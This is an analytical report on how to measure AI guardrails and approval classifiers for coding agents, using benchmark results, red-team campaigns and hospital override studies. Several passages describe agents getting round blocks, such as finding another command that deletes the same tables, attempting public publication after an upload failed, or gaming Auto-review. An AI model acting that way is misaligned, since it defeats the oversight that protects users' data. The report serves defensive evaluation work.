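- When the guardrail read the text that the system had actually received, it blocked 28 to 30 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44, so its share was 41% to 45%.
- When the testers gave the guardrail the plain request from the benchmark's records, it blocked 98 and the model refused about one, for a share of 99%.

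No deployed guardrail would have access to the benchmark's records, so the 99% could occur only in a test. Zhang and colleagues found that several released sets of test code make this mistake easy because they don't clearly separate the plain request from the text the system receives. They found no published result inflated by the mistake, apart from the one in their own experiments.

The 0% result also shows how a false positive rate can mislead. When requests were in a part of the message the guardrail couldn't read, it blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones. A dashboard would show a perfect false positive rate, even though the guardrail hadn't examined any of those requests.

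The share still only describes the refusals that occurred. Because the guardrail acts first, every request it blocks counts as its refusal, including those the model would have refused anyway. Finding out how many harmful answers the guardrail prevented also requires running the same requests without it, as Zhang and colleagues did. The table shows the results per 100 requests when the guardrail read the system's input.

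| Model and request format | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail's share | Harmful answers without guardrail | Harmful answers with guardrail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, format 1 | 28 | 45% | 57 | 48 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, format 2 | 30 | 41% | 39 | 25 | 14 |
| Pixtral-12B, format 1 | 28 | 44% | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| Pixtral-12B, format 2 | 30 | 41% | 51 | 31 | 20 |

Across the four rows, 116 blocks coincided with 59 fewer harmful answers, or about one for every two blocks. In the other cases, the model would probably have refused anyway or given a useless answer. The block count was almost the same in every row, but the reduction in the last row was more than twice that in the first. Some of this variation is chance, because the models don't give identical answers each time.

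A third model in the study is a more extreme case. Without the guardrail, it refused nearly all of the 100 requests and gave only three harmful answers. The guardrail therefore prevented only three harmful answers, although it blocked all 100 requests, which looks like perfect performance.

### Measuring against no guardrail

How much harm a guardrail can prevent depends on the model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models without a guardrail. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 to 62.7% for a small model adapted for medicine. A guardrail that blocked every question would have the same block count with either model, but it would prevent about two unsafe answers from GPT-5.3 and about 690 from the small model.

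A guardrail that prevents little today may still be worth keeping as a backup. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, while a version with additional medical training did so for 61.2%. If a company switched from the original to the medical version, its guardrail would have far more unsafe answers to prevent. The block count might not change, so the company would need to compare the new model's answers with and without the guardrail to notice the difference.

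Wu and colleagues measured harm by coding agents with and without approval on SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can each go wrong in a specific way, such as deleting data or exposing a password. They also tested their own guardrail, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the effects to a reviewing model.

| System | Commands blocked | Tasks with at least one block | Tasks that ended in harm |
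|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | none | none | 19.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 4.6% | 36.6% | 18.6% |
| TS-Guard | 22.8% | 65.7% | 18.8% |
| Caper | 23.7% | 78.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10.1% | 48.6% | 14.8% |

The block rates don't predict the changes in harm shown in the last column. TS-Guard and Caper blocked nearly the same share of commands, but harm fell by less than one percentage point with TS-Guard and by 13 points with Caper. TS-Guard also blocked about five times the share of commands that gpt-oss-safeguard did, with practically the same effect on harm.

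The researchers designed Caper themselves and revised the benchmark's scoring rules to remove false alarms, so their results call for some caution. Under the original rules, 22.9% of tasks ended in harm without approval, compared with 19.8% for TS-Guard and 9.0% for Caper. The contrast is smaller than under the revised rules but still large.

The auto mode row is harder to interpret because auto mode ran inside Claude Code with other companies' models, while the run without approval used a different program to operate the agent. The nearest thing to an unguarded run inside Claude Code is YoloFS, which blocks nothing but shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. With YoloFS, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm. Auto mode therefore seems to have prevented harm in roughly 5% or 6% of tasks, although it blocked something in almost half of all tasks.

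A guardrail can make the outcome worse. In the 102 tasks with a damaging tool, 71.6% ended in harm without approval and 94.1% with TS-Guard, a difference too large to be due to chance. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands in the dangerous tasks and their twins, but it blocked the damaging command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. It may have increased harm by blocking inspections of the tool that might have revealed the danger. Such blocks would raise the block rate while making the agent less careful.

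An organisation should compare the guardrail with whatever it would otherwise use, which isn't always running without any approval. Anthropic notes that auto mode's 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who previously skipped all permission checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every command carefully.

To see what would happen without a guardrail, a company can replay tasks from its logs in disposable copies of its systems, once with the guardrail and once without. It could also switch off a rule about a minor matter in a random selection of sessions and compare the results with sessions where the rule stayed on. Shadow mode, in which the guardrail records what it would have blocked but lets it go ahead, is less suitable for dangerous actions because the harm would be real.

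### What a blocked agent does next

Because a blocked agent keeps working, whether the block prevented anything depends on what the agent does afterwards.

In one of Wu and colleagues' test cases, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, but the command for it would also delete three tables. With auto mode, the command ran and deleted the tables. Caper blocked it because the database had shrunk in the disposable copy. The agent then read the migration script, made a backup, and ran only the part the user needed, so the migration succeeded and all the tables survived.

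Suppose instead that after the block, the agent found a different command that deleted the same tables, and the guardrail allowed it. The log would still contain one block followed by several allowed actions, as in the case where everything went well. Someone counting blocks would credit the guardrail with preventing the same harm in both cases.

An obstacle can also push an agent towards a more dangerous action than the one it planned. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an upload to a company drive failed for an ordinary reason, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public website. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. If a guardrail had caused the first failure, the block would have led to a worse attempt.

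Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials, but they don't explain how they decided that a solution was acceptable. If the evidence is only that Auto-review allowed the second attempt, or that the attempt stayed inside the sandbox, a harmful workaround that Auto-review missed would count as a success. OpenAI does separately monitor attempts by Codex to game Auto-review.

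Suppose a guardrail correctly blocks 100 unrelated harmful actions. In 55 cases the agent tries another route, and in 11 of those the new route does the same harm. In the other 45 cases the agent asks the user, who approves the original action 20 times. The 100 correct blocks therefore prevented only 69 harmful outcomes.

To get that number, someone has to check how each task ended. Wu and colleagues used a program to check the files after the agent finished each of their 102 dangerous tasks. They counted a task as harmful if the protected file was missing or had lost its original content, no matter which command was responsible or how many others the guardrail had blocked.

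## How tuning the rules changes the rates

Teams often change their guardrails by moving thresholds, deleting rules that annoy people, adding exemptions and installing new versions. Any of these changes can make block and override rates look better while letting more harmful actions through.

### Moving a threshold

Many guardrails give each action a score and block everything at or above a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, auto mode's classifier now scores actions on an internal severity scale in most sessions. Presumably it blocks those above some cut-off. The table shows an invented guardrail that scores 1,000 actions from 1 to 10. Ten of the actions are harmful.

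| Blocks scores of | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and above | 9 | 90 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5 and above | 8 | 12 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 8 and above | 5 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold can only remove blocks, so false positives fall (or stay the same) and misses rise (or stay the same). To reduce both, the guardrail has to get better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

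Wu and colleagues show the difference with their 102 dangerous tasks and matching safe twins. They gave one approving model varying amounts of information:

| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the model's prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
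| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the dialogue reduced harm but increased false blocks, much as lowering a threshold would. Adding the observed effects reduced both. With a weaker model, adding the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%, so a team that tracked only false blocks would have missed the increase in harm.

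### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's cautious first stage alone and for both stages together. The lower half of the table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 generated data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |
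| Harmless actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Total blocks | 8,585 | 483 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

If Anthropic had switched on the second stage in a live product, blocks would have fallen by 94% and false positives by 95%, and precision would have improved. Dashboards tracking blocks and false positives would not have shown that the number of harmful actions getting through had risen from about 7 to 17.

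The second stage can release a flagged action but can't block one that the first stage allowed, so adding it could not have lowered the miss rate. The 52 real actions are too few to estimate how much the miss rate rose, but misses also rose on the generated attacks, from 18 to 57 per 1,000.

The second stage is still quite selective. It released 95% of the mistaken flags but only about 11% of the correct ones. Releasing flags at random until the false positive rate fell to 0.4% would have raised the miss rate to about 96%.

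Whether this was a good trade depends on the base rate of harmful actions and on how much damage each kind of error does. In the example, the second stage avoids about 780 false blocks for every extra miss. If 1% of actions were harmful instead of 0.1%, it would avoid only about 77. Most developers would probably accept the first trade, since a false block usually leads to one retry. The second is harder to justify if some of the missed actions delete production data.

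### One noisy rule

Suppose a rule fires 1,000 times a week and 50 of those blocks are correct. Users complain, so the team considers deleting or refining the rule.

| | Keep | Refine | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks per week | 1,000 | 195 | 0 |
| False positives | 950 | 150 | 0 |
| Harmful actions caught | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Precision | 5% | 23% | undefined |

Refining the rule and deleting it both cut its blocks by at least 80%, and deletion looks better when judged by blocks or false positives. The guardrail's overall precision is almost the same either way. If the other rules make 2,000 blocks a week, of which 350 are correct, overall precision rises from 13.3% to 18.0% with the refined rule and to 17.5% without the rule. The important difference is that deletion loses 50 correct blocks a week, while refinement loses five.

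The refined rule produces about three false positives for each harmful action it catches. The part the team removed produced 160 for each, so dropping it was reasonable.

In auto mode, a refinement might name a trusted destination. By default, the classifier treats a company's other code repositories as external and blocks pushes to them. Anthropic recommends that organisations start by listing their source-control organisation and key internal services, which resolves the most common false positives. The classifier still reviews each push and can block one to an untrusted server.

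Before choosing, the team should read the five catches it would lose, because five deleted scratch files matter less than one deleted database. It should also check whether other rules would have caught any of the 50, since deleting this rule would then lose fewer than 50 catches. The figure of 50 is probably an estimate. If reviewers read 200 of the 1,000 blocks and found ten correct ones, the 95% interval for the weekly total would be about 27 to 90.

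### What allow rules remove from the count

An allow rule reduces blocks by sending fewer actions to the guardrail. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as one that permits every command beginning with `python` or `node`. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

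Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or of the people who wrote rules. In the first case, about 97% of the people who wrote a shell rule wrote one that allows almost any command. In the second, about 24% of active users had such a rule. Apart from these hand-written rules, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

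Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules in Codex. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another Codex agent with no approvals and no sandbox.

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 shell commands a week, 20 of them harmful. The guardrail has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The team then adds a broad allow rule for `python`, which covers 6,000 of the commands, including 15 of the harmful ones.

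| | Before the allow rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commands examined | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Blocks | 116 | 44 |
| Blocks ÷ all commands | 1.16% | 0.44% |
| Blocks ÷ examined commands | 1.16% | 1.10% |
| Harmful commands let through | 4 | 16 |

When coverage falls from 100% to 40%, blocks fall by more than 60% and four times as many harmful commands get through. Recall and the false positive rate on the examined commands stay the same because the guardrail itself hasn't changed, and the drop in coverage is the only sign of the problem.

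When a developer with a rule that allows `python` commands moves from manual approval to auto mode, auto mode suspends the rule. The classifier then starts to review thousands of commands that used to run unchecked, so the number of blocks may jump even though the agent is doing the same work.

Narrow allow rules stay in force in auto mode, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let through a destructive argument its author didn't anticipate. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends these rules as well. Turning it on would probably increase the number of blocks but lower the block rate per reviewed action, since most of the commands added to review are routine.

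An organisation can also remove protection by accident. In auto mode's rule lists, the entry `"$defaults"` stands for all the built-in rules. An administrator who writes a list of soft rules without it discards every built-in soft rule, including those against force-pushes, production deploys, and scripts piped straight from the web into the shell. The number of blocks would fall, and the administrator might well conclude that the new list had fixed the false positives.

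### One system, two false positive rates

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports false positive rates of 0% and 36% for the same guardrail in two configurations. The guardrail, OpenParallax, is an open-source system for agents that checks each action against fixed policy rules, then with 37 text patterns and a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. Doubtful cases go to a language model, and a few of those go on to a person.

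The classifier gives each action a confidence score for being an injection. OpenParallax blocks the action if the score is 0.85 or higher, and otherwise sends it to the language model. In the default configuration, seven types of action, such as writing a file or sending an email, skip the classifier and go straight to the language model. In the maximum-security configuration, no action skips the classifier.

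| | Default | Maximum security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 277 of 280 | 280 of 280 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 mistaken blocks, each with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would have released none of them. It was trained on the text of prompts, and it misclassified ordinary file contents and emails as attacks.

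The language model made the other four mistakes, on shell commands that both configurations route the same way. Fokou attributes these to the model's answers varying between runs. The default configuration could therefore have had up to four false positives in another run, and the change of configuration explains only 28 of the 36 percentage points of difference.

The same variation may have affected the results on attacks. One of the three attacks that got past the default configuration was `env`, a command that lists environment variables. Presumably both configurations also route it the same way, so the second run's better result may be due to chance.

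Fokou presents the two configurations as a choice for operators, with the stricter one for high-security environments. The test had more than five attacks for every harmless action, which makes the stricter configuration look more practical than it would be where attacks are rare. At the measured rates, using it for 10,000 actions that included ten attacks would mean about 3,600 false blocks for roughly a one-in-ten chance of stopping one more attack.

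### Tuning to the test

OpenParallax did worse in earlier testing, when its policy failed to protect password files, some system files and the agent's own settings. Fokou added rules to cover them, along with 17 new text patterns, and then reported the results above. Fokou calls this "the normal lifecycle of security policy", and it is a sensible way to improve a product. But the paper describes no separate attacks for the final measurement, so the 98.9% block rate partly reflects how thoroughly Fokou fixed the failures the test had revealed. New attacks might succeed more often.

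Choosing the best-scoring version of a guardrail can improve the published score even when no version is actually better than the others. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 52 harmful actions. Every version has a true miss rate of 17%, and their errors are independent. The luckiest version will typically miss about four actions, or 8%. If the team releases that version and publishes its score, the published miss rate will be less than half the true rate.

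Anthropic's 52 real actions may have this problem to some degree. Anthropic tuned the first stage "on our real overeagerness testset" and used the same set to compare different inputs for the classifier. The first stage's 6.6% is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and the 17% may be too.

The usual remedy is a held-out test set of cases that the people tuning the guardrail never see. These cases must also resemble what the guardrail checks in real use. OpenParallax's classifier was 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from its training collection but blocked 14 of 50 harmless agent actions, because the examples were prompts rather than actions.

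Anthropic used a better-matched held-out set when it hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations and held back another set. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

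Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it missed 120 out of every 1,000. The new version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this without separate results for each set.

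Reporting gains and losses separately is useful because a net improvement of 42 attacks can hide 18 new weaknesses. Neither Anthropic's article nor Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports how the changes affected the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that are blocked. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked more of everything would also catch many of its earlier misses. The 2% loss does suggest that Anthropic did more than lower a threshold, since that alone wouldn't make the classifier allow attacks it used to catch.

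Anthropic also cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe ordinary traffic. A held-out set also becomes less useful over time, because a company that adjusts its guardrail after each result gradually tunes it to that set too. Apollo Research expects to run new campaigns when new versions of a guardrail ship, which would help if each campaign includes new attacks.

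### When a rate becomes a target

Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a manager tells the team with the noisy rule to halve its 3,000 weekly blocks. Deleting the rule would take a minute and remove 1,000 of the 1,500 blocks the team needs to cut. Refining the rule would take longer and remove fewer. A few broad allow rules would remove the other 500, and the team would hit its target with much less protection than before.

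A target for more blocks causes different problems, because the team could meet it by writing vague rules, counting every retry as another success, or blocking earlier. Apollo Research points out that a guardrail can step in when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent executes or publishes it. Stepping in when the change is introduced produces many blocks of changes that the agent would never have executed or published.

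A team can use a guardrail's block rate to look for problems or to persuade stakeholders that the guardrail works. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, tells customers that a guardrail with a very high block rate "may be too aggressive" and that one with zero blocks may be misconfigured. Both are reasonable grounds for investigating. But the company also suggests using the results charts to show stakeholders that the policies are "actively protecting your application". A team that has to show this every quarter has a reason not to investigate a high block rate too closely.

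False positive targets have a similar weakness, because a guardrail that blocks nothing has no false positives. A team needs to pair any such target with coverage and with recall on a held-out set, and someone other than the people tuning the guardrail should control that set. Trębacz and colleagues list the measures of Auto-review friction that OpenAI monitors in production: how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, approvals and rejections, delays, user overrides, and frequently flagged commands. A team that tuned to these measures alone would tend to make the reviewer more lenient. OpenAI looks for misses separately, using attacks by people and by AI systems.

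### Comparing two versions fairly

Comparing last month's block rate with this month's mixes changes in the guardrail with changes in the work. Replay avoids this by running both versions on the same recorded actions. The result is a table like this one, for 50,000 invented actions:

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 150 | 90 |
| Old version allows | 60 | 49,700 |

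Reviewers need to read only the 150 actions on which the versions disagree. Suppose that 6 of the 90 actions blocked only by the old version were harmful, and 18 of the 60 blocked only by the new one. The new version then catches 12 more harmful actions and wrongly blocks 42 fewer harmless ones (42 of the 150 instead of 84). The comparison doesn't require knowing how many harmful actions are among the 49,700 that both versions allowed, because both missed the same ones. The team learns which version is better on this traffic, but not the recall of either.

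A fair replay must give both versions the information they would have had at the time. For example, Anthropic says auto mode's classifier now receives a repository's current state before it evaluates a command that could discard uncommitted work. If the team didn't save that state, the replay can't test the classifier on the same input. The team should also run the old version twice, because a guardrail that uses a language model might give different results for the same action. If the two runs differ on 40 actions, a similar number of differences between the old and new versions is little evidence that the new rules changed the guardrail's decisions.

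Replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a different decision. If the new version blocks the fifth action in a session, the later actions in the recording still come from a session in which the fifth action ran. Measuring harm or lost time requires live sessions, ideally with the version assigned at random.

Shadow mode tests a new version on current traffic without those gaps in the record, while the old version continues to make the decisions. TrueFoundry calls this audit mode and logs the results as `audit_mode_blocked`, separately from real blocks, so that the block rate doesn't include actions that went ahead. TrueFoundry also has a category for requests that a guardrail edits, for example by removing personal details. If a team changes a rule from blocking to editing, the block rate falls although the rule still catches the same requests.

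Once a version is live, the team should mark every change on the chart of its rates, including changes it didn't make. Anthropic documents several such changes in Claude Code. Version 2.1.211 began to allow pushes to almost any branch of the current repository, so blocks probably fell for teams that use many branches. Version 2.1.207 stopped reading auto mode rules from one of the project's settings files, so blocks may have risen for teams that kept their exceptions there. Organisations that keep `"$defaults"` in their lists also receive new built-in rules with each release, without editing anything. The command `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in force, so a team can save the output daily and check whether the rules changed on the day the block rate did.

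## Whether a high override rate means a bad rule or a resistant user

The rules that people override most often are an obvious place to start when tuning a guardrail. If people override 90% of one rule's blocks, the rule may be wrong nearly every time, in which case the team should fix or delete it. But the rule may instead be right, and people may be too busy to take it seriously. Deleting it would then remove a protection they need.

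Much of the research on this question comes from hospitals. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that it interacts with another drug, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can usually override the warning, and researchers can check the patient's records to judge whether the override was justified.

### When people keep correcting the rule

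The person overriding a block often has information that the guardrail lacks. A guardrail that stops an agent from deleting a branch may have access only to the conversation and the command, while the developer remembers merging that branch last month. If dozens of people who know their own work keep overriding the same rule, the simplest explanation is that the rule is wrong.

Google judges its static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it, by how developers react to their warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but not incorrect warnings that lead developers to tidy up the code. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives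 for warnings during code review, and none for checks that stop code from compiling.

By this definition, a rule whose warnings people ignore 90% of the time has a 90% effective false positive rate, whether or not the warnings are correct. The standard is sensible for code quality warnings, because a warning that changes nothing only takes up the developer's time. It is harder to defend for a guardrail against data loss, where ignoring one correct warning can do more harm than reading a thousand wrong ones.

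The effective false positive rate also depends on what counts as positive action. In May 2009, Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings and fixed 16%. The rate was 84% if only fixes count, and at most 56% if bug reports count too.

Google's later tools let developers click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. By January 2018, they clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, so fewer than 5% of the clicks were negative. That figure doesn't include developers who ignored a warning without clicking either button.

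### When people ignore a correct warning

Overriding a warning takes a second, and any harm usually comes later or falls on someone else. An emergency doctor may never see the patient again, and a developer who approves a risky deployment on Friday may not have to repair it on Saturday. If everyone works under the same pressure, they may all override the same correct rule.

People can also agree that a rule is wrong when the real problem is an unclear warning. One of Google's checks concerned a text-formatting function that accepts only one kind of placeholder, `%s`. Developers kept using other kinds, and about once a week someone reported that the check had miscounted the placeholders. According to Sadowski and colleagues, the check was right every time. The team rewrote the warning to say that the function accepts only `%s`, and the reports stopped. A manager who judged the check by its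 complaints would have deleted it.

Hospital studies contain stronger evidence that people override correct warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, including one of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues. In that study, doctors overrode 78% of the warnings about patients with poor kidney function, and expert reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The same doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings, but the reviewers judged 92% of those overrides appropriate, so a dashboard of override rates would not show the difference.

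Only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients were harmed. Poly and colleagues list increased harm from inappropriate overrides for all five.

A bad rule can also create resistant users. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors overlook the warnings that matter. The habit may outlast the rule that caused it. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 warnings a month, 100 of them correct, and people override 90% of them. The team refines the rule so that it produces 140 warnings, 98 of them correct. If people still override 80% out of habit, they override 112 warnings. Only 42 warnings were wrong, so at least 70 of the overrides, more than half, are now the users' mistakes.

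### Judging the warning and the response separately

In *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011) address this ambiguity by having experts judge whether the warning in each case was appropriate and whether the person's response was appropriate. Together, the two judgments give four possible outcomes.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
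|---|---|---|
| Appropriate warning | Success | Non-adherence |
| Inappropriate warning | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

An unintended adverse consequence might be that a doctor obeys a mistaken warning and lowers a dose the patient needed. Override rates don't count such cases, because the doctor followed the warning.

The table below applies the framework to two invented guardrails. Each made 1,000 blocks, and users overrode 900 of them.

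| | Guardrail C | Guardrail D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks that users accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Correct blocks that users overrode | 20 | 710 |
| Mistaken blocks that users overrode | 880 | 190 |
| Mistaken blocks that users accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 98% | 21% |

C needs better rules. D's rules are fairly good, with a precision of 80%, but users override most of its correct blocks. Deleting either guardrail would sacrifice about the same amount of protection at first, since users accept only 80 correct blocks from C and 90 from D. But D has more room to improve, because the team might persuade users to accept some of its other 710 correct blocks, while C has only 20 others.

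In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 warnings from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged only 28 of the warnings relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 warnings (93%), and 340 of those overrides were justified. Park and colleagues blame rules that don't account for the individual patient's condition.

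The doctors still weren't very good at spotting the warnings that mattered. They overrode 96% of the irrelevant warnings, but also 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%). The study can't show how useful the hospital's warnings were in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 medications whose warnings doctors often overrode and left out warnings about drug interactions.

McCoy (2010), in her dissertation *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury*, studied software at Vanderbilt University Hospital that warned doctors when a patient's kidney function worsened and the patient was taking a drug that might need adjusting. Kidney specialists reviewed 487 of these warnings and judged 80% appropriate, yet doctors had initially deferred 67% of them. Doctors deferred 75% of the inappropriate warnings and 65% of the appropriate ones, so a deferral was only slight evidence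 that a warning was wrong.

The doctors eventually changed or stopped 80% of the drugs. Some of those treatments would have ended anyway, but an earlier comparison at the same hospital suggests that the warnings had an effect. Doctors changed or stopped the most toxic drugs about 40 times per 100 episodes of worsening kidney function before the hospital introduced the warnings, and 61 times afterwards. Other changes at the hospital may account for some of that improvement. Even so, someone who looked only at the initial deferrals might have switched off a warning that was helping.

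McCoy's results also include correct overrides of appropriate warnings. For 53 of the 391 appropriate warnings, the specialists thought the doctor should not have changed the treatment. Sometimes it is enough to know about a risk and watch for it. Similarly, a guardrail may correctly stop an agent from deleting a database table, and the user may be right to release the block after checking that a backup exists.

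### Why override rates vary so much

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) covers 34 studies of warnings about drug interactions. Doctors overrode 55% to 98% of the warnings. Part of the variation comes from how the studies defined an override and how the software displayed the warnings. Hospitals also disagree about which interactions are serious enough to warn about.

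The 55% comes from a study of 24,849 warnings at two sites in Massachusetts over 36 months. Another study in the same table has the same number of warnings, sites and months, but an override rate of 60%. The two studies probably cover the same warnings, so the difference probably comes from different ways of counting overrides or from a copying error.

How researchers count overrides can make a much larger difference than that. An earlier study at the Seoul hospital used only the software's log and found an override rate of 62%. When Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had cancelled a prescription after a warning and then issued the same one again within 48 hours. Of the 182 warnings in their sample that the log classified as accepted, at least 155 were really overrides. (The hospital had also changed the supplier of its rules between the studies,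 and Park and colleagues had picked frequently overridden warnings, so the record review explains only part of the increase to 93%.)

AI guardrail logs also don't record overrides in which the user runs a blocked command some other way. To count these, a team could search its systems for the same command on the same target within a day or two of the block.

There is even less agreement about how many overrides are justified. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the justified share ranged from 29% to 100% overall and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. These ranges are rough. The 0% comes from a study with only 15 overridden drug interaction warnings, according to Villa Zapata and colleagues' table. For kidney warnings, Poly and colleagues give a range of 27% to 87.5%, which leaves out the 12% that their own table lists for Nanji's study.

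A higher override rate can come with fewer unjustified overrides. Poly and colleagues include two studies of intensive care by Wong and colleagues, one covering 2009 to 2011 and the other 2016 to 2017. In the earlier study, doctors overrode 74% of kidney warnings, and reviewers considered 27% of the overrides appropriate. In the later study, doctors overrode 97%, and reviewers considered 87.5% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors therefore made about 54 unjustified overrides per 100 warnings in the earlier study and 12 in the later one. The studies may have covered different software and different patients, so they don't show that prescribing improved.

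Override rates also vary by setting. In a Korean study of drug interaction warnings included in the same review, emergency doctors overrode 94% of warnings and doctors on general wards 57%. An emergency doctor may be giving one dose where a ward doctor is prescribing a week's supply, which would make the same warning less relevant. Emergency doctors may also have less time to read it. The two rates fit both explanations equally well.

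An override rate therefore depends on the rule, the users and the setting. Like a block rate, it can change when only the mix of work changes, for instance if the emergency department produces a larger share of the hospital's warnings than before.

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings lead users to ignore them all. But researchers have seldom measured fatigue separately, and if a high override rate is the only evidence of fatigue, fatigue can't also explain the rate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

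Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. This would separate users who have become worse at responding from users who are correctly ignoring bad warnings. They acknowledge that the idea is untested.

### Faulty inputs and poor timing

Sometimes the rule is sound and the user is paying attention, but the warning is based on bad data. Of the 96 warnings that McCoy's specialists judged inappropriate, 10 involved a laboratory error and 16 involved a drug that had interfered with the blood test. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* describes similar faults, such as warnings that conflict with the list of drugs the patient is taking.

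A guardrail for agents could go wrong in the same way if its list of trusted servers was out of date. Users would be right to override its blocks, but rewriting the rule wouldn't help. This kind of fault often has a clear start date, when nearly all users begin overriding the rule at once.

A correct warning can also appear at a bad time. At Vanderbilt, the main kidney warning appeared as doctors were trying to finish entering orders, and several members of the team might see it before anyone dealt with it. In the earlier Vanderbilt study, the median number of deferrals before a definite response was four, and the maximum was 56. If a team defers a warning four times and then changes the drug, the override rate is 80% when each appearance is counted separately, even though the team did what the warning recommended.

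Some of those deferrals may have come from people who weren't responsible for the drug. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed research on matching warnings to clinical roles, for instance by sending some to pharmacists. Similarly, a developer whose agent triggers a block on a shared database may be the wrong person to decide whether to lift the block.

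Software companies have found that timing alone can change how people respond. TechBeacon describes a team that began running an analysis tool on each code change during review. The analysis was the same as before, but developers then fixed more than 70% of the problems the tool reported. At Google, developers made little use of an early dashboard of FindBugs warnings because it was outside their normal routine.

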